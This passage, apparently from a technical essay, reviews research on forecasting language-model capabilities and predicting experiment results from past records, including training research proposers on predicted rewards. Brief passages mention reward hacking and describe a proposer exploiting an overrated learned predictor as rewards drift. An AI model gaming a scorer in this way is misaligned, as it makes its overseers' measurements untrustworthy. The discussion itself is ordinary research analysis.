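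Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found such reversals in real results. They compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of conversational question answering. The RedPajama models improved sooner when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did better when they measured it on computer code.

A team choosing a data mixture therefore has to look at test scores, but small models may all score close to zero on hard tests. As a result, the scarcity of large runs affects data decisions more than architecture decisions, for which loss is usually enough. There are partial workarounds. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites earlier work that used a small model's losses to discard poor training text and improved test accuracy in models with 3 billion parameters.

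Scores above zero can be hard to extrapolate too. Lourie, Hu and Cho examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly along the simple curve that researchers had proposed. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or had too much noise or too little trend to forecast. The 39% depends on the choice of curve, so it isn't the share of capabilities that could ever be predicted. A sudden rise, for example, may follow an S-shaped curve.

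Whether scores on a test scale predictably also depends on the details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, the test of common sense that Snell's team used, rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. One study found no trend on a test of yes-or-no questions because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Someone who has learned from one company's records which tests scale predictably can't assume that the same tests will do so elsewhere.

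### Getting a signal from models that score near zero

Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task brings the jump forward, so that it appears in weaker models with a higher pretraining loss. More examples bring it forward further. The team described the score as

score = *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the pretraining loss, *B* is the score before the jump, *E* is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and *A* is how steeply it does so. With *D* fine-tuning examples, the starting point is

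*E*(*D*) = *c* + *k*(log *D*)<sup>α</sup>.

They estimated the constants by fine-tuning weak models on different amounts of data. Then they reduced *D* to the few examples that fit in a prompt, to find the loss at which a model would show the ability without fine-tuning.

The team fitted this law to saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 of the true loss. The forecasts worked at up to 4.3 times the compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on school mathematics, but only about twice the compute on the other two tests.

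A margin of 0.1 is generous, though most of the errors were smaller. Under law A in the earlier example of two scaling laws, lowering the loss by 0.1 from its value at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP takes more than four times the compute. A forecast could be off by that factor in compute, which is about as far ahead as the method can predict, and still count as a success. The method also needs a model trained with perhaps a quarter of the target's compute. For a $400 million run, that means a $100 million run, although a company may already have a suitable model from the previous generation.

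Snell's team used the method to correctly predict which of two versions of the same model series, trained on different data, would improve first on MMLU. This is only one comparison, but loss isn't enough to make this kind of decision. The team also tested Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a difficult programming test, where they solved almost none of the problems. The team forecast that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion, but couldn't check this.

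Small models can also reveal more if they get part of the answer, as van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues showed in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026). The team gave models the beginning of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger "teacher" model with access to the solution influenced the choice of each token. In its simplest form, the law that they fitted is

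accuracy = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(β<sub>1</sub>*C* + β<sub>2</sub>*H* + β<sub>3</sub>)</sup>),

where *C* is the logarithm of the compute and *H* is the amount of help. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. One more unit of help raises accuracy as much as β<sub>2</sub>/β<sub>1</sub> more orders of magnitude of compute, so small models with hints trace out part of the curve that models without hints reach only at much larger scale. On school mathematics problems, models below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP scored at most 2% without help. When they saw the solution with half its words hidden, every model from 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP upwards scored above 7%.

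The team applied the teacher method to runs of at most 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to forecast the score of a run a thousand times larger. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding runs of up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

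These are the best results so far for capabilities that small models barely show, but a frontier developer would have a harder time. The thousandfold forecast used a teacher from outside the family, and forecasts were poor when the teacher had to be the largest available model in the same family. The two methods that need no teacher were each far off beyond a tenfold increase in compute, and their average did well because one was too high and the other too low. The teacher method's average error was 3.3 points with three runs at each size, but 10.2 points with mostly single runs. The main comparisons also left out families in which every model scored zero without help, so they give little idea of how often the method would forecast an ability that never appears.

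Hints can also help a team choose between small models that are hard to tell apart because they almost always fail. Van Adrichem's team compared seven models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of problems from a mathematics competition. Testing the models with one attempt per problem and a hint ranked them about as accurately as five attempts without a hint. On a set of very hard questions from many fields, however, the right ranking was unclear, because the order by average success rate was almost unrelated to the order by chance of solving a problem at least once in 50 attempts.

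Another approach is to look inside a model during training for a structure that the capability needs. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) does this for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Induction depends on an attention head that looks at the previous token. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting point, the models acquired induction in almost exactly the order in which they formed this head. The gap between the two events was typically 15% of the training. The forecasts also held up in blind tests on two new set-ups. In another test, the researchers blocked induction but made the head useful for something else. The head formed in all ten runs, so a rule based on the head alone gave ten false alarms, while a rule that also checked other parts of the mechanism gave none.

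If this worked in large models, a developer could tell partway through a run which capabilities would appear later, without needing another run of the same size. But someone has to work out the mechanism first, and the method has succeeded only in small models.

### Agents and dangerous behaviour

Performance is harder to forecast for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. If a task has 100 steps and every step has to succeed, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes 37% of tasks, while one that gets 97% right finishes 5%. Real agents can often notice a mistake and recover, so task success depends less sharply on per-step accuracy, but the relation is also harder to calculate.

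Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, avoided the problem by working from release dates. They fitted a line to leading models' user ratings over time, then used an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into test scores. In tests on 38 earlier models, this approach had a typical error of about 9.5 percentage points, within a range of 8 to 20 points across the six approaches they tried. These checks all used ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and none involved agents.

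The team forecast that in January 2026 agents would solve 54% of the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Verified with simple supporting software, and 87% with the best available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the team's simple set-up and 62% with the best public one, so a training run's outcome depends partly on how people later use the model. Later scores are a poor check on the forecast, because an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026 found faulty tests in at least 59% of the 138 problems it examined.

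Pimpale's method relies on large runs that companies have already completed. It may give a reasonable idea of when agents will reach a certain score, but a developer can't use it to find out which data mixture or architecture will produce that score.

Methods for testing weak models for dangerous behaviour are mostly still proposals. Van Adrichem's team suggests that an agent could start partway through a successful attempt at a task, which would act as a hint. The team leaves both this and hints for safety tests to future work. Without a method like this, testing weak models is expensive. The team estimates that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At that price, a model with a 0.1% chance of success would need an average of $3 million to $5 million in attempts to succeed once.

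Hints might also help developers control behaviours such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. But developers can write hints only for behaviours they have thought of.

### Capabilities that nobody has thought to test

Every method so far starts from a capability that someone has named. Repeated attempts require problems with answers that researchers can check, fine-tuning requires examples, hints require worked solutions, and looking inside the model requires a known mechanism. None of these methods can forecast a capability that nobody has thought of. Wei and colleagues point out that developers don't deliberately include in training the tasks that models learn from a few examples in a prompt, so probably nobody knows every task a model can do this way.

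Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, at first worked only in large models. On mathematics word problems, it beat ordinary prompting only when training compute reached around 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so a team that tried it on small models would probably have dropped it. Fine-tuning or hints might have revealed its promise earlier, but only to someone who already suspected that it would work in a larger model. So far, researchers have confirmed their forecasting methods only on capabilities they already knew some models had.

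## Predicting experiment results from records of earlier experiments

The forecasting methods described so far depend on a formula or mechanism that researchers worked out in advance. A language model can instead read the code, settings and results of hundreds of past experiments and predict the result of a new one. The data-volume argument relies on this ability, and two studies from October 2026 measured how well it works.

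### How a research world model makes a prediction

The research world model that Wang and colleagues tested is an ordinary language model with a very long prompt. Most of their experiments used Claude Opus 5 with its parameters unchanged. A prediction takes four steps.

1. The prompt describes the setting *E*: the reference model, its training data and hyperparameters, the compute budget and the tests that decide the score.
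2. It gives the proposed change *a* as an exact edit to the code or settings.
3. It lists the history *H*. Each record contains the setting of a past experiment, the change and the gain over that setting's own reference.
4. The language model returns one number, *ĝ*, as its estimate of the median gain.

The estimate is a median because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. For pretraining, the team measured scores in bits per byte, a form of loss, so lower is better. If the reference scores 1.00 and the changed model scores 0.98, the gain is 0.02. Once someone runs the experiment, they can add its result to the history used for the next prediction.

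Sixteen predictions cost about $6.30 in total, compared with about $127 of chip time for a typical experiment in the study.

### What the records add

Wang and colleagues' 2,653 records come from experiments in nine settings, which took 171,862 H100-hours in total. Six settings involved pretraining small language models, two involved training existing models further, and one involved making a model generate text faster.

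In five of the settings, the team hid the results of some changes and had the model predict them, both with and without being shown the remaining records. The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the changes matches the true order and 0 when the two are unrelated.

| Setting | Records in the prompt | Changes to predict | Correlation without records | Correlation with records |
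|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (100 million parameters) | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Further training on mathematics | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Speed of text production | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

The records raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. Even 34 records helped with reinforcement learning, although the predicted gains there were off by about 4 percentage points on average.

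A harder test used only records from other settings. The team took five pretraining settings and had the model predict the results of 71 changes in one of them from 244 records of the other four. The team removed any record of the same change or a close copy. The mean correlation was 0.63 without records and 0.73 with them. It rose in all five settings, but in two of them the rise was small enough to be due to chance, and in one of those two the predicted gains became slightly less accurate.

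Records from other settings can also mislead. Nearest-neighbour prediction is a simpler method that finds the past changes most similar to the new one and predicts their median gain. With the same 244 records, it reached a mean correlation of 0.36, far below that of the language model without records. For example, it predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would improve the score by 0.018 bits per byte in a setting called Nanochat, because most of the similar changes had helped in other settings. But Nanochat's reference model already used Muon, and the change made the score 0.036 worse. Without any records, Claude Opus 5 predicted that the score would get 0.035 worse, presumably because it took account of what the reference model already contained.

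The team picked this single case as an illustration, but a record from a small run could mislead a learner about a large run in the same way, because the same change is made under different conditions.

Records also helped much more than extra reasoning. In the first setting in the table, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. The team tried 13 language models in this setting, and the worst with records (0.64) beat the best without them (0.62). These results support the premise that prediction improves with experience.

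The practical benefit is harder to judge. The team had the model pick 3 of 16 changes and compared the best of those 3 with the best of all 16. In the five pretraining settings, random picks fell short by an average of 0.0111 bits per byte. The model's picks fell short by 0.0025 without records and by 0.0012 with records from the other settings. The model's general knowledge therefore removed most of the shortfall, and records removed about half of what remained. That further improvement of 0.0013 is smaller than the chance variation between repeated runs of the same reference model, which had a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.006.

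The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show whether an experienced researcher with the same records would have done better or worse.

### Why errors about large effects matter

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested how well language models predict results without records of earlier experiments. Three models proposed and carried out 288 ideas on eight small machine-learning tasks, such as recognising dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. In half the prompts, the team asked for an idea that would improve the score, and in the rest for one that sounded sensible but would make it worse. Five models then read the current code, the idea and the exact edit, and predicted the new score. After the team dropped failed runs and unusable predictions, 269 ideas remained.

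Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an *R*² of 0.49, so its predictions accounted for about half the variation in results. The worst model, Kimi K3, scored 0.13. Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of the ideas. Its accuracy varied widely between tasks, with an *R*² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. In one dog-breed case, it predicted that a change would make the result much worse, but the change improved the result by almost as much as the predicted drop.

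More reasoning helped the three strongest models here. It raised Opus 5.5's *R*² from 0.35 to 0.49, which is an increase in correlation from 0.59 to 0.70. That is a larger effect than Wang's team found, but still much smaller than the effect of adding records in their study.

Every model underestimated large effects. To compare tasks, the team expressed each change in units of σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average, and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ.

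Scaling the predictions up to correct this underestimation would make them worse. A line fitted to Opus 5.5's predictions as a function of the real changes has a slope of 0.61. By a standard identity, the line fitted the other way round, with real changes as a function of predictions, has a slope of *R*² divided by that number, or 0.49/0.61 ≈ 0.80. The model's large predictions are therefore already too large on average, and when it predicts an improvement of 2σ, the real improvement averages about 1.6σ. It underestimates the ideas that turn out to have large effects because it can't identify them in advance, as is true to some degree of any imperfect forecaster. Luck adds to the underestimation, since the team ran each idea only once.

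When experiments take little compute, a team with a hundred ideas can run the ten with the highest predictions. It uses only the order of the predictions, so their exact values hardly matter. Using a simple statistical model, Bansal's team calculates that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks first would give about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

A team making an expensive decision usually needs to know the size of the effect to judge whether the gain justifies the cost. Suppose the team runs a large test only when the predicted gain is at least 2σ. If the prediction errors are normally distributed and the predictor is as accurate as Opus 5.5, only about one in ten of the ideas that would really gain 2σ will pass. If the team lowers the threshold to 1σ, nearly two thirds of them will pass, but it will have to test almost twelve times as many ideas. That is feasible when a test takes 15 minutes, the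 limit in Bansal's study, but impossible when it takes a hundred days.

A team can correct a predictor that is consistently wrong about size if the team has enough results to compare with the predictions. Bansal's team had 269 results, while a company making the same correction for frontier-scale runs would have a few a year.

### Training a predictor on the records

By 2012, methods for tuning hyperparameters already used past results to choose the next experiment. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned language models on past outcomes to pick the better of two research ideas, and Bansal and colleagues note that fine-tuned models have given the best results on that task. More recent work predicts scores directly. *TasteVal* (2026) tests such predictions on 1,173 experiments, and Lin and colleagues use predicted results to train a model that proposes experiments.

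Fine-tuned predictors can be accurate on familiar problems. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the logs of almost 500,000 programs for 17 machine-learning tasks. The model correctly predicted the output of 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models that were prompted without fine-tuning. But the new programs were for the same 17 tasks. Copying the final score of the most similar program in the logs gave a prediction within 5% of the true score 56% of the time, compared with 78% for the trained model.

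A predictor's test score can greatly overstate how well it predicts new experiments if its training data included runs similar to the test cases. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, measured this effect for forecasts of training runs. The predictor sees the first 20% of a run and predicts the rest. It scores 0 if it does no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 if it is perfect. One trained predictor scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same sweep (a set of runs that differ in only a few settings) and 0.28 without them.

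The same study suggests that records help mainly when they come from similar runs. The team gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three most similar past runs from other sweeps. This barely helped when the database held 17 runs, but it cut the error on loss curves by 39% when the database held 1,726, which the team attributes to closer matches. Frontier-scale runs have almost no close matches in any database.

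More records can make predictions worse if most of them come from a different kind of run. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 918 past runs and then on 8,727, most of them public pretraining runs. Its score on reinforcement-learning runs fell from −0.08 to −0.64. The drop was smaller, from −0.03 to −0.32, when the model also received a description of each experiment. On loss curves, the version with descriptions and the most records matched the best language models.

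A predictor can partly make up for a lack of matching earlier experiments if it understands why a change has its effect. In another test, Zhao's team trained 72 models with 124 million parameters and froze part of the network partway through some of the runs. The freeze came after the 20% of the run that the forecasters saw. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the freeze and correctly identified the worse run in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the freeze would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. This reasoning could in principle work at any scale, but the test used only small models.

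### The gap in scale

The experiments in Wang and colleagues' records took about 65 H100-hours each on average. At 40% of the chip's peak speed, that is about 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used an estimated 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than five million times as much. All 2,653 experiments together used about one two-thousandth of that run's compute. Bansal's experiments were even smaller, since 15 minutes of work, even on an H100, takes less than a billionth of Grok 4's compute.

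The success with records from other settings doesn't narrow this gap, because those settings were all similar in scale. All five used models of 100 million to 190 million parameters, and average chip time per experiment varied by less than a factor of seven. The language model had to allow for different architectures and training recipes, but hardly at all for size. The hypothetical design change discussed earlier, which saves compute only in smaller runs, would have looked useful in all five settings.

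Frontier companies have records of much larger experiments than academic researchers do, so the gap they face is smaller. But large experiments are expensive. At $3 per H100-hour, the price Wang's team uses, $10 million buys about 47,000 experiments of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, 470 of 10<sup>22</sup> or fewer than five of 10<sup>24</sup>. Even if a company spends equally on every size, almost all of its records will be of small experiments.

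### Testing a predictor across scale

To find out whether a predictor works beyond the scale of its training data, researchers have to train it on small runs and test it on larger ones. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) come closest to doing this in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*. They took about 5,100 public pretraining runs from two projects, Marin and Step Law, and fine-tuned a language model on runs with at most 430 million parameters. The model learned to predict the difference between a configuration's final loss and the loss predicted by Hoffmann's scaling law. They then tested it on new runs within that range of sizes and on runs with up to 1.2 billion parameters, which used up to ten times as much compute as any run in the training data.

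| Test runs | Average error of the trained predictor | Average error of Hoffmann's law |
|---|---|---|
| Marin, familiar sizes | 0.011 | 0.057 |
| Marin, larger sizes | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Step Law, familiar sizes | 0.010 | 0.070 |
| Step Law, larger sizes | 0.022 | 0.044 |

The predictor clearly learned something about larger runs from records of small ones, since it ranked the larger runs well, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98. But its error grew by half on one set of runs and more than doubled on the other, and it lost much of its advantage over the simple formula. It also tended to recommend learning rates that were too high for the larger models, especially those furthest from its training data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned this bias from the small models.

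The Marin runs come from the optimizer study, and Qiu's team disputes that study's conclusion about Muon. The dispute is over a difference of about 1% of the loss, or roughly 0.03. That isn't much larger than the predictor's average error of 0.017, although errors that affect both optimizers equally would cancel out in a comparison.

Zhang's team left out runs that were unstable or failed to converge. That makes sense for predicting loss, but a developer planning a large run also needs to know whether it will fail. Zhao and colleagues included failed runs in their tests and found no method that reliably predicted failure.

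*AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) tested the related skill of choosing good settings. In one task, the agent, a small language model, learned from pretraining runs on 2 billion tokens and then chose the learning rate and batch size for runs on 20 billion. Before the agent was trained, it picked the highest available learning rate for a model with 536 million parameters. After training, it chose one about a third as high and got a slightly lower loss. It had learned that larger models need lower learning rates, a rule that might hold well beyond the training data. But this was again only about a tenfold increase in scale.

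Studies of a single design have extrapolated over larger increases in compute. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a team of particle physicists fitted a scaling law to runs of at most 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, then trained five models with up to 113 times as much compute. The forecasts were all within 1% of the actual loss. This shows that loss can be predicted across a hundredfold increase in compute, but not that anyone can predict which of two designs will do better across the same increase.

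A proper test of research judgment would have to measure how the gains of many different changes vary with scale.

1. Choose perhaps 100 changes to architecture, optimizer and data, including some that researchers suspect will help only small models or only large ones.
2. Run each change, and a reference model without it, at several sizes up to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Record all the settings, and keep the failures.
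3. Give the predictor only these records, and have it commit to the gain of every change at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute.
4. Run the larger experiments, and report the error separately for each distance.

If researchers hold out every run above a certain size for testing, the predictor has to extrapolate from smaller runs to larger ones, as a developer does. The usual practice of holding out a random part of the records would not test this, because the predictor could be given a change's results at 10<sup>19</sup> and 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and only have to fill in the one at 10<sup>20</sup>.

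*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does this on a small scale. Its team left out each of four model sizes in turn and treated the error on the largest, 680 million parameters, as the best estimate of the error in forecasts for still larger models. Reporting results separately for each distance matters because accuracy can fall sharply beyond a certain point. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, for the test scores it examined, forecasts were useful only when they were made from models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute.

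Unlike a scaling law, a language model may have been trained on reports of how a well-known change performed in large runs, in which case a correct prediction shows memory instead of judgment. The larger runs should take place after the model has made its predictions, as they did in the physics study, or at least after its training data cutoff.

The predictor should also have to beat the simple rule that every change has the same gain at large scale as in the largest small run. If 90 of the 100 changes keep their direction at large scale, this rule gets the direction right for those 90 and wrong for the other ten, which are the cases that call for judgment. Researchers should therefore report the results for those ten separately. Comparing the predictor with experienced researchers who make predictions from the same records would be just as useful.

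A large company could afford such a test. At $3 per H100-hour, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP costs about $21,000, so 100 changes and one reference would cost about $2.1 million. The runs of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would cost ten times as much, or about a twentieth of the estimated cost of GPT-4.5. But Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used 5,000 times as much compute as a run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The test would measure how quickly predictions get worse with distance, and a developer planning a frontier-scale run would have to extrapolate that measurement as well.

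## Learning to choose experiments when few can be run

A system that predicts results well may still be poor at thinking of experiments. The most direct way to teach that skill is reinforcement learning on real experiments, with each proposal's measured gain as the reward. Lin and colleagues calculated the cost of doing this even for small language models. A typical set-up, with 100 training steps, 32 research situations per step and 8 proposals per situation, produces 25,600 proposals. If each takes 45 hours on a B200 chip, the total is 1,152,000 chip-hours. The team pays about $14 an hour, nearly three times the price used earlier, so training would cost over $16 million.

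A large company could afford that, but the cost rises in proportion to the size of the runs. At $3 per H100-hour, testing the same 25,600 proposals at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP each would cost about $5 billion, and those runs would still be far below frontier scale.

### Training on predicted results

Lin and colleagues replace nearly all of the real runs with predictions. Their method uses three language models. The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, is the one being trained. The predictor, GPT-6 Sol, is a research world model with fixed parameters. GPT-6 Astra turns proposals into working code.

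1. The team runs 100 proposals on a set of training tasks, each of which specifies a model design, a size and a training budget. It gives the results to the predictor.
2. The proposer reads a task and up to eight earlier results for it, then writes eight proposals.
3. The predictor estimates the gain from each proposal. The reward is this estimate, scaled so that tasks are comparable and capped so that no single estimate dominates. Proposals that repeat earlier ones or can't work lose reward, and unusual ones earn a little extra.
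4. Training makes proposals more likely if their reward is above the average for their group of eight.
5. After steps 16, 40 and 64, the team runs 30 to 40 of the proposals that the predictor rates highest, and adds the measured results to its records.

By step 96 the proposer had written about 24,600 proposals, and the team had run 200 experiments, including the first 100.

The team then tested the proposer on ten new tasks and ran its proposals as real experiments. On ordinary language models, the proposals improved the score by an average of 0.0171 bits per byte. GPT-6 Sol's proposals improved it by an average of 0.0065, or 0.0062 when it could read 300 real records. Before training, the proposer's proposals made the models worse by an average of 0.0079. The trained proposer also beat GPT-6 Sol on diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing them in order.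 The experiments and predictions cost $40,100, compared with $60,000 for the 300 records.

The lead over GPT-6 Sol varies much more than these averages suggest. The table gives the average gain for each family of ordinary language models, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Model family | Test situations | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol with 300 records | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 29 | 5.5 | −1.2 | 7.4 |
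| Qwen3 | 12 | 20.2 | 29.8 | 67.6 |
| Nanochat | 17 | −1.4 | 0.7 | −1.9 |
| Marin | 2 | 5.9 | 16.6 | 15.2 |

The Qwen3 family accounts for a fifth of the test situations but almost four fifths of the trained proposer's total gain. Without Qwen3, the proposer's average gain falls to 4.4, compared with 3.1 for GPT-6 Sol. The proposer did better than GPT-6 Sol with records in only 52% of situations. Its proposals were also riskier, with 39% making the model worse, compared with 30% for GPT-6 Sol with records. A team running small experiments can discard failures cheaply, but a proposer that is wrong this often would be a poor guide to a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

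The results show that a model can learn to propose better experiments from only 200 real ones, but not that the skill carries over to larger models. The test models had 115 million to 486 million parameters, while some of the training tasks used models with 760 million or more, so the proposer was never tested on models larger than those in its training tasks.

Simpler ways of learning from the records failed. Fine-tuning the proposer to imitate the 300 recorded proposals lowered its average on ordinary language models from −7.9 to −12.2, and using only the successful proposals lowered it to −23.0. A few hundred examples of what worked were too few for imitation to help, and a company has far fewer from frontier-scale runs.

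### How a learned reward drifts

Reinforcement learning rewards the proposer both for proposals that work and for those the predictor overrates. To measure the effect, Lin and colleagues trained a second proposer with a predictor that kept its original 100 records throughout. At step 16, this predictor ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly. By step 128 it ranked only 37% correctly, which is worse than chance, so its rewards were by then steering the proposer towards the worse proposals.

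Proposals from the two training runs differed, so the team also had the predictor score the same proposals with and without the corrections.

| Proposals written at | Pairs in the right order, original records | Pairs in the right order, corrected records |
|---|---|---|
| Step 64 | 49% | 64% |
| Step 96 | 46% | 61% |
| Step 128 | 44% | 61% |

The corrections clearly help, although even the corrected predictor is wrong about more than a third of pairs.

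One change to Nanochat, which altered how much text the model processes between updates, shows how drift happens. None of the original records covered this change, and the predictor rated it as an improvement, although it made the models worse in real runs. With fixed records, the change's share of the Nanochat proposals rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64. In the training run with corrections, the first round included seven proposals with this change, five of which made the model worse. The predictor then reversed its rating, and the change's share fell to 8%.

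When the team chose the correcting experiments at random instead of running the highest-rated proposals, the average gain fell from 17.1 to 10.8. Part of the reason was a single misleading success. Replacing one kind of attention layer in OLMo-3 improved the model by 1.4% on a training task, and the predictor began to rate that change more highly. The change then appeared in 53% of the proposals for the OLMo-3 test tasks, which differed from the training tasks only in model size or training budget, and on average it made those models worse.

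Despite drift, a proposer whose predictor had 200 fixed records and no corrections averaged 14.8 at step 96, well above GPT-6 Sol. The ranking fell below chance with only 100 records and after long training, so a team that starts with more records or stops training earlier may avoid much of the damage.

### When the correcting run is itself large

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, worked out mathematically what an imperfect predictor costs. They train research agents in a similar way, with predicted rewards for about 90% of the groups of proposals and real experiments for the other 10%. They write the predicted reward as

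*r̂* = *r* + *b* + ξ,

where *r* is the true reward, *b* is the predictor's bias for that proposal and ξ is random noise. If training uses only predicted rewards, the gap between the agent and the best possible one after *T* steps is at most

(1 − γμ/4)<sup>*T*</sup> Δ<sub>0</sub> + O(*B*²) + O(γ*V*).

Here γ is the size of each training step, μ is a positive constant, Δ<sub>0</sub> is the gap at the start, *B* is the largest bias and *V* is the variance of the training signal. Longer training shrinks the term with *T*, and smaller steps shrink the term with *V*, but neither affects *B*². The earlier formula *b*² + σ²/*n* has the same problem, because no number of small runs could reduce *b*.

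The result is a worst-case limit, and the proof assumes a well-behaved problem in which training can't get stuck. Bias in predictions from small runs is also harmless when it is the same for every proposal in a group, because the agent learns only from how the proposals compare with one another. Suppose changes A and B would improve a large run by 0.01 and 0.02. If a predictor trained on small runs estimates 0.03 and 0.04, both estimates are too high by 0.02, and the agent still learns to prefer B. If it estimates 0.05 and 0.03, it overestimates A by more than B, and the agent learns to prefer A.

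Yang and colleagues reduce the bias with a rule that converts predicted scores into real ones, fitted to the proposals that have both. This made training three to four times faster than running every experiment, with equal or better results. But the rule never reverses the order of two predictions, so it can't help when the predictor scores the worse change higher. To limit the harm from such errors, the method gives more weight to the real experiments when the predictions are less accurate, so an agent with useless predictions learns mainly from the real experiments.

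This safeguard would leave the agent with almost nothing to learn from if it relied on frontier-scale runs. Lin's team used 100 correcting runs. At $400 million each, the estimated cost of GPT-4.5, 100 frontier-scale runs would cost $40 billion and take the whole industry about 15 years at six or seven a year. Each run would also combine many changes, so it would correct the predictor much less than a run that tests one proposal.

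A company could instead do the correcting runs at the largest size it can afford to repeat. A hundred runs of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, costing about $21 million in total, would reveal changes that stop working by that size. They wouldn't reveal a change that helps at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP but hurts at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the proposer would learn to favour such changes if the predictor overrated them.

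The company can also limit how hard it trains against the predictor. Lin's team made its first correction after about 4,100 proposals, when the ranking was still good. Using a predictor to sort a few hundred ideas from human researchers is much safer than training a proposer on tens of thousands of its predictions, because people don't adjust their ideas to suit the predictor's mistakes.

### Choosing experiments within a fixed budget

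A researcher facing a new problem also has to learn from a few experiments on that problem. *TasteVal*, by Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research, compares how well models and human experts do this. Its eight tasks cover work such as choosing training data, pretraining, fine-tuning, modelling human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret so that no model can learn the answers in advance, but the paper describes a similar one that isn't in the benchmark. In that task, the researcher has to choose 500 million of about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages to minimise the loss of a small model trained on them.

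The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 and 120 hours in total. The team recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same budgets and the same coding model but no AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

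The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the experimental compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute another researcher needed to reach it. If the expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the multiplier is the time the expert took to reach that lower score divided by the model's 40 hours. The team tested 20 models, usually with six attempts per task. The last column of the table shows their final scores, on a scale where 0 is a very simple solution and 1 is the expert's result.

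| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |

Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models therefore end up only slightly ahead of an expert's result, but they reach it much sooner than earlier models did, which is what matters when experiments are scarce.

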